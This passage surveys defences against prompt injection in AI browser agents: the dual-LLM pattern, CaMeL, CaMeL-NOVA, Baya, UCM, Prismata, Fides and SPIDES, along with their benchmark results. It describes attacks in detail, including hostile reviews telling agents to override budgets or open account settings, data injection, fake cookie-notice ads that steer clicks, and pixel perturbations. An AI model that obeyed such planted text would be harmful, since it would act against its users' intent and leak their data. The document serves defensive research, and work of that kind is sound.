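A hostile review can't change an agent's choice of actions if the agent made that choice before reading the review. In several designs, one model writes the whole task as a program, using only the user's request, and ordinary software then runs it. A model that reads web text while the program runs can supply a value, such as a rating, but can't add a step. Even if no model detects the attack, this prevents control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker makes the agent take actions outside the user's task. However, the model writing the program has to predict which actions will be available on pages it hasn't seen.

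### Two models and a controller

The idea is older than AI browsers. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and can use tools, such as one for sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, carries out the planner's commands and stores the data.

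If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The planner tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

The planner receives the names VAR1 and VAR2 but never the text they stand for. An instruction hidden in the email might falsify the summary, but it can't make the planner delete the user's messages. The summary is as untrustworthy as the email, because the quarantined model might copy the hidden instruction into it. Willison therefore lets the planner receive the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can verify it, for instance by checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories.

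Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. The planner also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text an attacker has persuaded the user to paste.

### CaMeL's labelled values

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in the design and built a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025) relays their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner has the quarantined model extract both. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model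 may return the attacker's address, and the planner's command then sends the document there. This is data injection, because the attacker has changed only a value that the command uses.

CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values were derived from which others. It tags each value with its source and who may read it. The researchers call these tags capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's unforgeable references. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow an email to a trusted address but require the user's approval for any other.

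Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and frequent requests for approval would again lead users to approve everything. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he struggles with such policies. But he considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. CaMeL may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's computer, and the company running the planner would never see the user's emails.

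### A hostile review in a fixed program

For the request "add the best-rated headphones under $200 to my cart", a planner might write this program:

```
1  found = search_products("headphones")
2  affordable = items in found with price below 200
3  for each item in affordable:
4      item.score = quarantined_model("What is the average rating?",
                                      item.page_text,
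                                      answer = number from 0 to 5)
5  best = item in affordable with the highest score
6  add_to_cart(best, quantity = 1)
```

The planner can't name a product because it hasn't read the page, but it can specify how the software should choose one and what to do with it.

Piet and colleagues give the example of a $2,000 pair of headphones with a review that tells agents to ignore the user's budget and buy the headphones. An agent running the observe-act loop would read this review just before choosing its next action. Line 2 of the program compares the price with 200 and drops the product, so no model reads the review.

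If the attacker instead posts a review on a $150 pair that tells agents to open the account settings, line 4 passes that text to the quarantined model. The model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, the interpreter rejects any answer other than a number from 0 to 5, and no line of the program opens the settings.

A review that tells the model to answer "5" could succeed and put the $150 headphones in the cart instead of a better pair. The harm is limited to one product within the user's budget, and the program doesn't buy it. CaMeL's policies would be little help here because a shopper has no list of trusted headphones to check against, the way an email assistant can check an address against the user's contacts. A better solution is to get the rating without the model. If the shop supplies the average rating as a separate number, the planner can use it directly, and nothing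 written in a review can affect the choice.

### Why browsers make planning difficult

Browsers offer clicks and keystrokes rather than functions like search_products, and an agent usually has to look at a page to know where to click. A menu shows its options only after someone opens it, and a cookie notice may cover the button the agent needs.

CaMeL's tests avoided this difficulty by using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants use named tools such as send_email. The planner is told in advance what each tool does and what kind of result it returns. Researchers have adapted this approach to browsers either by having the planner prepare for many possible screens or by building named functions for websites beforehand.

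### CaMeL-NOVA plans for many possible screens

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues presented CaMeL-NOVA, which adapts CaMeL to agents that control a computer through its screen. The planner writes a single program with branches for the situations it expects. The quarantined model can interpret screenshots, and each branch has three kinds of step:

1. **Observe.** The quarantined model describes the screen, or a function collects the text and elements of the page.
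2. **Verify.** Another call to a quarantined model compares this observation with a prediction that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that answer. It might ask the quarantined model for a button's coordinates, click there, and check whether the screen has changed.

The planner writes all these calls without seeing their results, so its programs have to handle many possible outcomes. The table compares the average size of these programs with that of programs for AgentDojo's named tools.

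| | Named tools | Screen, without observe-verify-act | Screen, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a CaMeL-NOVA program is fallback steps that a given run never uses. They are worth having because UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 35 of 60 tasks with CaMeL-NOVA and only 11 with the simpler programs, given three attempts per task.

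Some tasks are still hard to plan without reading the page. In one, the user has drugs.com open and asks to browse the natural products database. The route goes through a page about drugs and medications, then a list of categories. Planners often left the site too early and went to a search engine, which could lead them to a different database from their training data. An agent in the ordinary loop could read the page's links and try the likely ones.

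### How much performance CaMeL-NOVA keeps

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in Chrome, office software and other desktop applications. In the ordinary loop, the model solved 109 tasks that the benchmark can grade automatically. When the researchers ran those tasks with CaMeL-NOVA, at least one of five programs succeeded in 62 of them (57%), but the first program succeeded in only 31 (28%).

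The higher figure applies only if something can pick out the successful program. In a user's own browser, a failed attempt may already have posted a message or placed an order, so the 28% is closer to what a user would experience. To save time and money, the researchers also limited the baseline, an ordinary agent, to 15 steps, which reduced its overall score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

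They also report a 19% relative improvement for small models, based on UI-TARS rising from 24.4% to 29.0%. However, UI-TARS had three attempts for the higher score and only one for the lower. Counting only first attempts, it would have scored about 22% with CaMeL-NOVA, slightly worse than without it.

The planner seems to matter more than the model that looks at the screen. On 60 tasks, three very different quarantined models scored between 65.0% and 68.3% within five attempts. When the researchers varied the planner on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the two weakest planners solved 4 each. Newer planners may therefore recover more of the lost performance.

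The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a related design in which the planner writes one step at a time and receives little more than the names of earlier results. Fides solved about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it called the planner at every step.

### Branch steering with a fake cookie notice

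In CaMeL-NOVA, an attacker can't add a step to the program, but the quarantined model's answers determine which branch runs and where each click lands. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on these answers branch steering. Their main example exploits the fact that almost every browsing program starts by dismissing a cookie notice:

1. The attacker buys an advertisement on a page the agent is likely to visit and makes it look like a cookie notice.
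2. The program asks the quarantined model to find the cookie notice.
3. The model returns the coordinates of the advertisement.
4. The program clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's site.

Websites that host advertisements usually check where the advertisements link, so this direct version would often fail. The attacker can get around the check by linking the advertisement to a harmless site with laxer rules and placing a second fake notice there. This works if the program is written to dismiss at least two cookie notices. The program doesn't detect that it is on the wrong page, because it searches only the current screen for each notice.

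The researchers tried two checks. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page's DOM, where Google labels simple banner advertisements "Advertisement". This check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used such banners. In the more flexible HTML5 format, the advertiser supplies the banner's code and can replace that label with one for a cookie notice. The second check adds a model from a different vendor, which also examines the screenshot. It flagged 5 of 10 attacks that used HTML5 banners.

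Each check also wrongly flagged a real cookie notice in three of eight harmless Chrome tasks, at least once in five attempts per task. These samples are small, but a check that misses about half of the attacks and can interrupt over a third of ordinary browsing tasks isn't good enough for everyday use.

In another attack, the researchers altered the pixels of a banner on drugs.com until UI-TARS clicked on a particular drug instead of the link the user wanted. The model also gave a plausible reason for the click, that the drug was a natural product. Neither check detected the attack. Finding the right changes required access to the model's internals, which an attacker wouldn't have for a commercial model.

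Foerster and colleagues argue that an attacker can do serious harm only if the program already includes the actions the attack needs. An attacker can't redirect a bank transfer unless the user has asked for one. Even then, the attacker would probably have to mislead the quarantined model at least twice, about the recipient and about the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a program that both reads and sends information.

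The researchers call actions absent from the program "structurally impossible", but this is true only of the program's commands. Piet and colleagues point out that a page that misleads the quarantined model can redirect a planned click to a different button. A click meant to dismiss a cookie notice could, in principle, submit an order. Fixing the program in advance protects the user more if each command always has the same effect.

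### Named functions for websites

In a May 2026 position paper, Piet and colleagues propose giving commands a fixed meaning. They argue that web agents should write programs using named functions for each website, such as search_products and add_to_cart. Most websites already carry out users' actions through structured requests to a server, so developers could wrap these requests in functions with documented effects. A language model acting as a compiler would write the program before anything read the site, and a separate interpreter would run it. Piet and colleagues call this compile-and-execute, and the later system Baya uses the name compile-then-execute.

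Named functions alone don't stop an attack, because an agent in the ordinary loop could still obey an instruction in a review and make a valid call to add_to_cart. To prevent this, the program has to be complete before the reviews arrive.

To estimate how many tasks can work this way, the researchers examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. Six people judged whether someone could write a program for each task from the user's request and a complete list of the site's functions. For 699 tasks, or 81%, the program wouldn't need a language model while it ran. The other 161 needed a quarantined model for judgments such as finding dissatisfied customers or choosing the "best" repository. No task required new planning after the agent had read a page.

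Programs for 91% of the GitLab tasks needed no model, compared with 9% of the Wikipedia tasks, where the answer is usually in an article's text.

Nobody ran an agent on these tasks, so the result shows what might be possible with better websites. The assumption of complete functions is a large one, because the forum's existing programming interface supports only a third of its 129 tasks. WebArena consists mostly of self-contained requests, so it can't show how often real users ask an agent to follow instructions on a page.

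Fixed programs also handle unexpected results poorly. In one task, a search for "COVID location tracker" found nothing because the project's description didn't contain the word "tracker". An agent that reads each result before choosing its next step would notice the empty result and try a shorter search, but a fixed program does so only if its author planned for an empty result.

### How Baya works

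Later in 2026, Chow and colleagues from the same Berkeley group presented Baya, a working agent of this kind. It has four main parts.

The researchers wrote an interface for each test site by hand, as a set of functions. For example, search_products takes a search term and returns a list of products with details such as name, price, rating and availability. Each function's documentation states what must be true before the call, what the call changes, and which errors it can produce. The researchers used the site's own programming interface where a suitable one existed, and otherwise wrote scripts that operate the page. They also had to find unwritten rules. The shop's documentation says that product options are optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails unless the request includes a size and colour.

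In the compiler, a coding agent receives the user's request and searches a catalogue of functions, because GitLab alone has more than a thousand. The agent then writes a Python program and tests it with invented website replies. The agent works in a sandbox without access to the network or the user's login details.

A separate process with the user's login details runs the program on the live site. The program can call a quarantined model to interpret text, but only 11 of the 627 programs the researchers analyzed did.

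**Error reports.** A program may still fail because of an undocumented rule, and the compiler needs the reason for the failure to revise the program. But an ordinary error message might include text from a product description or a username, which would give an attacker a way to reach the compiler. Baya therefore returns only messages that the interface generates, such as a note that the quantity is missing. The compiler can revise the program up to three times. This protection would fail if a function copied outside text into an error message, but Chow and colleagues consider that a violation of the interface's rules and leave it out of their threat model.

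### Baya's results

The researchers compared Baya with two agents that use the observe-act loop. One could use the browser and the same functions as Baya, and the other could use only the browser. The completion rates are averages over three models on 581 WebArena tasks. The attack rates come from WASP, a security benchmark, with one of the three models replaced.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that diverted the agent | Time per task | Model cost per task |
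|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Loop with browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Loop with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The most restricted agent completed the most tasks, probably in part because a compiler specifies all the conditions of a task together and tests them. In one case, the user wanted the number of orders a customer had completed in the last four months and the total spent. The loop agent filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer, so it reported someone else's figures. Baya's program included all three conditions.

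Baya's advantage over the better loop agent was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On some shop tasks the loop did better, because a page can offer a shortcut that the functions lack. For example, reordering an item takes one click on the order history page, while a program has to find the old order, create a new cart, and fill in the shipping and billing details.

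The researchers excluded 42 tasks as vague or impossible and all 31 tasks that involved more than one site. Baya's results therefore don't cover work across several sites, which is a large part of what AI browsers offer.

Baya takes almost four times as long as the loop agent with the same functions, mainly because it writes and tests a full program first. An earlier version that produced a simpler structured plan took only 82 seconds but completed fewer tasks. Users who repeat similar tasks could reuse saved programs, which would reduce the average delay.

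### What WASP measures

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) aims to test web agents against realistic attackers. Many earlier tests let the attacker control a whole website, or counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a harmless phrase. In WASP, attackers can only do what an ordinary user could do on copies of GitLab and Reddit, such as creating an issue or posting a comment. Of their 21 goals, 12 are the GitLab goals that Meng and colleagues used to test CELLMATE, and nine are on Reddit, such as changing the user's email address. The benchmark combines each goal with two harmless user tasks and two ways of presenting the injection, which makes 84 attacks.

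WASP has two attack scores. The intermediate rate is the share of runs in which the agent starts to follow the injection, and the end-to-end rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. In the original tests, up to 86% of attacks partly succeeded, but agents often failed to complete the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and this protection could disappear as agents become more capable.

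The 16.2% and 25.5% in Baya's comparison are intermediate rates, which measure how often the agent was diverted. Completed attacks were much rarer. The researchers tested the two loop agents with three models on two sites, and the attacker succeeded in only one of these twelve combinations, in 5.6% of runs. Baya scored zero on both measures, so its advantage is large for diversion but small for completed attacks.

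The loop agent sometimes matched Baya's security while completing more of the users' tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same functions, the loop agent, like Baya, had an attack success rate of zero on both sites. On the forum, it completed 91.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 61.1% for Baya.

WASP uses prewritten attacks. This is less of a weakness here than in tests of trained models or detectors, because Baya's compiler reads no web content, so an attacker gains little by rewording an attack on it. An attacker who adapted to Baya would target the website functions, the error messages or the values in the program, which WASP wasn't designed to test.

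### Building and trusting the functions

Baya works on a few websites because researchers wrote the functions for them. Someone would have to write functions for every other site and update them whenever the site changed.

A language model could explore websites and write the functions, but it would read reviews and comments while doing so. Piet and colleagues describe how a planted instruction could lead it to write a get_reviews function that also sends data to the attacker. Every later program that used this function would leak data, even though the compiler had never read a hostile page. To prevent this, they suggest writing the functions from the site's source code or from recordings made with test accounts, then checking that each function does only what its documentation states. Doing this for large numbers of sites remains unsolved. Website operators could publish the functions themselves,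 but this would take even more work than writing CELLMATE's sitemaps.

Piet and colleagues accept that the observe-act loop remains the better choice for sites without functions, sites that change often, and open-ended exploration. If a program fails unexpectedly, they want the software to stop and ask the user before switching to the loop, and then either limit the agent to reading or require approval for every change. An AI browser built this way would still depend on the limits and confirmations that existing products use.

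Both Berkeley papers also leave data injection largely unsolved. A compiled program would still pay an invoice to an account number that an attacker had changed. Likewise, if a quarantined model checks a software change before the program approves it, an attacker could cause the model to label harmful code as safe.

### Tasks whose instructions are on the page

For some requests, the planner can't write a program in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find an email from their boss and follow the instructions in it. The planner can't write the steps without reading the email. If it reads the email, the sender can choose the steps, and the sender might be impersonating the boss.

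The planner could prepare a few options, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a file, and let a quarantined model choose among them. This works if the user's boss usually asks for the same few things, but every added option is also available to an attacker. Piet and colleagues note that a program that could freely call other agents and carry out their answers would recreate the observe-act loop.

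This loss of flexibility is deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organizations, who say their designs explicitly prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". They consider the added security worth this limitation.

The user can also read the boss's email and type a new request. Chow and colleagues similarly suggest that when a program runs into unexpected requirements, the agent should explain the problem and let the user decide what to do. Typing a new request is safe only if the user understands the email's instructions. A user in a hurry might paste in the whole email, and the planner would then treat someone else's words as the user's own.

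A manufacturer's setup guide presents a milder version of the problem. The user may trust the manufacturer's steps but not the comments below them. A planner that never reads the page can't follow either, so an agent using the guide needs a way to see the steps without seeing the comments.

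## Hiding and labelling the untrusted parts of a page

A manufacturer's setup guide and the comments below it reach the browser as one page. An agent could follow the guide safely if the software removed the comments first. Two systems from 2026 work this way. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which Nikolić and colleagues presented in July, replaces the untrusted parts of a page with placeholders. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues presented in October, also tracks who wrote each part and who may read it, and checks this before every action. Both keep the observe-act loop, so the agent can still look at a page before deciding where to click. But someone has to mark which parts of each page are untrusted, and the web has no standard way to do this.

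### Placeholders and typed questions

In UCM, the site's operator marks each untrusted element in the page's code. Before the agent looks at the page, a script hides each one behind a placeholder such as "id: review:2". The agent still sees the layout, the site's own text and the position of every review. The agent works from screenshots, so the placeholders also cover any text inside untrusted images.

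Nikolić and colleagues count content as untrusted if the site's owner can't vouch for it. On Booking.com this includes hotel names, descriptions and photos, because property owners supply them.

Many tasks don't require anything behind a placeholder. An agent asked to show only pink shirts needs the shop's filter, not its reviews. When a task does depend on hidden content, the agent asks a quarantined model a question about one element and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from up to ten options that the agent supplies. For numbers, the agent also has to give a range. The software passes on the answer only if it fits the type, and discards the quarantined model's reasoning.

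Suppose a review on the laptop page tells AI agents to open the account settings. The agent asks whether this review complains about the screen, and the quarantined model answers yes or no. An attacker who fully controls that model can still only choose between yes and no, so they can't use the answer to name a page or give an order. If the agent asks for a choice from a list, it writes the options itself. It may ask at most five questions about any one element during a task, which prevents it from reconstructing hidden text letter by letter.

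The quarantined model's answer can still be false. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it queries the quarantined model about each hidden name in turn and acts on the first yes. If an attacker's project comes earlier in the list and its name causes the model to wrongly answer yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The attacker has to anticipate the task and can use only the project's name to do this. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

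A false answer does less damage when the agent combines it with many others. UCM sends each review to the quarantined model in a separate call, so a hostile review can corrupt only the answer about itself.

### UCM's tests

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted elements. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with UCM, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with UCM, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

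On a working copy of GitLab, masking made a few tasks impossible. For example, the agent couldn't report a contributor's email address because that isn't a permitted type of answer. When the researchers let the quarantined model return free text after the user had approved it, the agent completed as many tasks as an undefended one. This exception relies on the user to notice any malicious instruction in the text.

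To test security, the researchers used the 12 GitLab goals from WASP. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they strengthened them. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the injection, gave the hostile issues less suspicious titles, and had another model rewrite some attacks after they failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4, these attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with UCM. The test was small, but the 0% result is expected because UCM's design kept the injected instructions from reaching the agent.

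### Finding the boundaries without the site's help

UCM can hide an element only if something identifies it as untrusted. The researchers needed 15 to 30 handwritten rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Each rule matches elements by features of the page's code, such as a class name.

They also tested whether a language model could write these rules. The model can't safely read the page, because a review could contain an instruction to treat the review as trusted. The researchers therefore replaced all visible text with a note of its length, so a 79-character title became "[text:length:79]", and disguised the links and image names. This left the page's structure and the developers' names for its parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules from these and a short description of the site, then looked for anything it had missed.

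The table compares the model's rules with the hand-written ones, counting kinds of element, such as comments or usernames. F1 is 1 when the model finds every untrusted kind and flags nothing else. The other two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Site | F1 | Untrusted kinds missed | Flagged kinds that were trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.997 | 0% | 1% |
| Booking.com | 0.879 | 7% | 17% |
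| GitLab | 0.840 | 11% | 21% |

Flagging too much is mostly an inconvenience, because the agent has to ask about text it could have read. Missing an element is more serious, because it exposes the agent to whatever a stranger wrote there. When the researchers deliberately left the attacked GitLab text unmasked, 6% of the WASP attacks succeeded. That is close to the 8% that succeeded with the prompt warning, and there were too few attacks for the difference to mean much. Once an element is missed, only the model's own resistance protects the user, and an attacker can look for an element the rules missed.

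*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) infers the labels from the page's text as well as its structure, but reveals that text gradually. To decide whether a button belongs to the user's task, a model is given only the task, the button and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A second procedure starts with the outermost elements and works inwards, labelling each element before revealing its contents. If the model reads the heading "Customer reviews", it marks everything inside that section as untrusted without reading any of it.

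This fails if untrusted text encloses a button and nothing earlier indicates that the text is untrusted. To measure how often this happens, Villa and colleagues had language models annotate 5,664 pages, which contained about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these enclosed something to click or fill in, and 94 of those lacked a warning sign. The researchers report the 94 as 0.1% of all untrusted content, but they make up almost 9% of the cases where a wrong label could enable an action, although most were ordinary links.

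Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. In a separate check on 20 pages, a human expert would have withheld between 1% and 7% of the elements that the models left available. The expert needed about an hour per page, so people could not label much of the web by hand.

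### Labels that follow the data

Masking controls what the agent reads but not where the agent sends it. UCM has no rule against copying a trusted but private part of a page, such as an account number, into a public form. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and checking the labels before each action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to assistants with named tools such as send_message. Its system, Fides, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the assistant combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another,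 only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Fides gives a language model's output the combined labels of everything the model has read, because the output can depend on anything in its context. After the model had read one stranger's email, all its later output would be untrusted, and the assistant could do very little. To avoid this, Fides hides data behind variable names that the model can still use in commands. Willison's two-model design also does this, but Fides hides data only when reading it would make the context's label stricter.

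Before the assistant sends a message or moves money, ordinary code can check whether untrusted data influenced the choice of action and whether every recipient is allowed to read the contents. Fides can also record that an answer is only yes or no. An attacker can influence such an answer by at most one bit, so a policy may let the assistant act on it. UCM allows this for every typed answer.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. Hiding data without checking actions reduced this to 21. Some attacks still worked because the model could read a hidden value and then act on it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but the checks also blocked some legitimate tasks, such as when the user asked the assistant to read a bill and follow its payment instructions.

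Fides controls the data that an action carries, but an observer may still learn something from which action the assistant chooses. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would rule out nearly every outside action once the assistant had read something private. The agent that picked the union's registration option leaked its user's union membership in this way.

### SPIDES on a shop's page

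Fides relies on information that browsers lack. An email comes with a sender and recipients, and send_message has one known effect. But a web page mixes content from different authors, and a click can do almost anything. SPIDES therefore gets its labels from website operators and chooses its rules based on the site an action targets.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and has accounts only on those sites. These operators add labels to their pages' code for integrity and for who may read the content, which can be the user or an origin. SPIDES ignores labels from all other sites and treats their content as untrusted and public, so a phishing site can't gain trust by labelling its own pages.

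Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a product page from a shop on the list. The page contains three items:

- the heading, with a price of £79, which is trusted and public
- the latest review, which tells agents to email an outside address, and which is untrusted and public
- the last digits of a saved card, which are trusted but readable only by the user and the shop

The agent's context starts out trusted and public. Let *C* be the set of readers allowed for the context, and *R* the set allowed for an element. SPIDES hides the element if at least one of two conditions holds:

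- The element is untrusted and the context is still trusted.
- *C* ⊄ *R*, meaning that someone who may read the context may not read the element.

The first condition hides the review and the second hides the card, so the agent sees the price and two variables. It can pass a variable to a quarantined model, which may return free text, but SPIDES hides that text behind another variable. The agent can also reveal a variable's contents, and the context then takes on their label. Revealing the card shrinks *C* to the user and the shop, and revealing the review makes the context untrusted. The context's label never becomes less strict during the task.

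SPIDES then applies two checks to the agent's actions. An action passes the **trusted action** check if neither the context nor anything included in the action is untrusted. It passes the **permitted flow** check if the target site *o* may read everything that could be in the action:

*o* ∈ *C* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*,

where *R*₁ to *Rₙ* are the readers of any hidden values that the agent includes.

Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a listed site must pass the trusted action check, because the user may be logged in there. Typing without submitting needs to pass only one of the two checks, as does any click on an unlisted site. If an action doesn't pass, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks the agent from running its own code in a page.

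The table shows how these rules apply to the shop's page. In the last two columns, the agent types text it wrote itself but doesn't submit it.

| What the agent has revealed | Context label | Click "Buy" at the shop | Type at the shop | Type at another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Trusted, public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Card only | Trusted, user and shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
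| Review only | Untrusted, public | Ask the user | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both | Untrusted, user and shop | Ask the user | Allowed | Ask the user |

In the third row, the reviewer may control the agent, but the agent's context contains nothing private. If the agent tried to type the hidden card variable into another site, the card's own label would apply and SPIDES would require approval. To follow the review's instruction to send an email, the agent would have to click in the user's webmail, which also needs approval if the webmail is on the list.

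In the second row, the agent has read the card details and may type them into another site without asking. SPIDES allows this because no untrusted text has influenced the agent, on the assumption that the transfer therefore serves the user's request. This rule, which researchers call robust declassification, lets an agent copy an address from an email into an order form without interrupting the user.

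### Results on MicroNet

No existing benchmark had labels for every element, so Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites. It contains 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to steal data and half to cause an unauthorized action. The attacks come from hostile websites, users' posts and embedded frames.

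The researchers assumed that an attacker controls any model that has read untrusted text. In the 50 attacks that injected instructions, once the text reached the agent, the test software replaced the agent's reply with the attacker's chosen clicks. The software around the model still checked each action. The other six attacks supplied false data, and the researchers used the models' real answers for these because they couldn't script the replies in advance.

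SPIDES stopped every attack with all five models. The table gives the other results, averaged over five repetitions. The totals in the task columns combine the paper's separate figures for tasks that do and don't depend on hidden data.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Tasks completed, UCM | Attacks that beat UCM | Attacks that beat SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
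| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% | 6.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% | 6.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% | 4.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without a defence. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some replies about documents containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those documents from the main model. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

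UCM had a 0% attack success rate on WASP but not on MicroNet, because the two tests contain different attacks. Every WASP attack tries to give the agent an instruction, and UCM also blocked all 50 attacks of that kind on MicroNet. Of the six MicroNet attacks that supplied false data, between 43% and 63% succeeded, depending on the model. UCM's overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of attacks. If half of MicroNet's attacks had supplied false data, with the same success rates, UCM would have failed between 22% and 32% of the time. UCM gives the agent a typed answer and lets it act on the answer freely, whereas SPIDES marks the context as untrusted once the agent has read such an answer and asks before the next consequential click.

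UCM never asked the user anything in this test, while SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The researchers also tried a version of UCM whose quarantined model can return free text that stays hidden from the agent. This version blocked every attack without asking for approval. With Claude Sonnet 5, it completed 72% of tasks, compared with 82% for SPIDES. Some users might accept the lower completion rate to avoid having to judge requests.

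### The case against restoring the same-origin policy

SOPGuard prevented all the leaks in its own benchmark but stopped fewer than half of the attacks in MicroNet, partly because MicroNet includes harmful actions and leaks within a single site, which SOPGuard isn't designed to prevent. Zverev and colleagues argue that the goal itself is flawed, because restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

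A test on a social network shows that checking origins isn't sufficient. The user has a private recovery email address and a public profile, and a hostile direct message tells the agent to copy the address into the profile. The address and the profile are on the same origin, so SOPGuard raised no warning, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile field because the network was allowed to read it, but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the agent had read the hostile message.

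In one task, the agent checks a discount on a speaker by taking the product's name from a deals site and looking up the usual price on a shopping search engine. Nothing private moves between the two sites, so approval isn't necessary, yet SOPGuard requested it in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES requested no approval in 21 of the 25 runs.

Both examples support the argument, but SPIDES doesn't fully solve the problem within a site. Its labels identify readers by origin, so they can't distinguish a friend from a stranger on the same network. SPIDES also assumes that a site does nothing important until the agent submits a form. If the social network had saved the profile automatically as the agent typed, the recovery address would have become public. SOPGuard is also easier to deploy, since it needs only each page's web address and can work on today's websites without their operators'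 help.

### What SPIDES depends on

SPIDES's guarantee holds for any model, but only if the labels, the list of trusted sites and the user's approvals are correct.

If an operator on the list leaves an element unlabelled, SPIDES treats it as trusted and public unless a surrounding element has a label. This saves work because operators mark only the exceptions. But if a shop adds a new review panel and forgets to label it, the agent receives strangers' text as trusted content. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has a more cautious default, which treats a tool without labels as able to change things. A similar default for web pages would hide most of an unlabelled site, which would be safer but might make the agent useless there.

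The list of trusted sites matters just as much. If it includes a dishonest site, that site can label an attacker's text as trusted. If it omits a shop where the user has an account, SPIDES treats the user's details there as public and lets the agent click "Buy" even after reading a hostile review. An honest shop that hasn't labelled its reviews is therefore unsafe whether or not it is on the list. Until a site adds labels, the only safe option under SPIDES is to keep the agent logged out of it.

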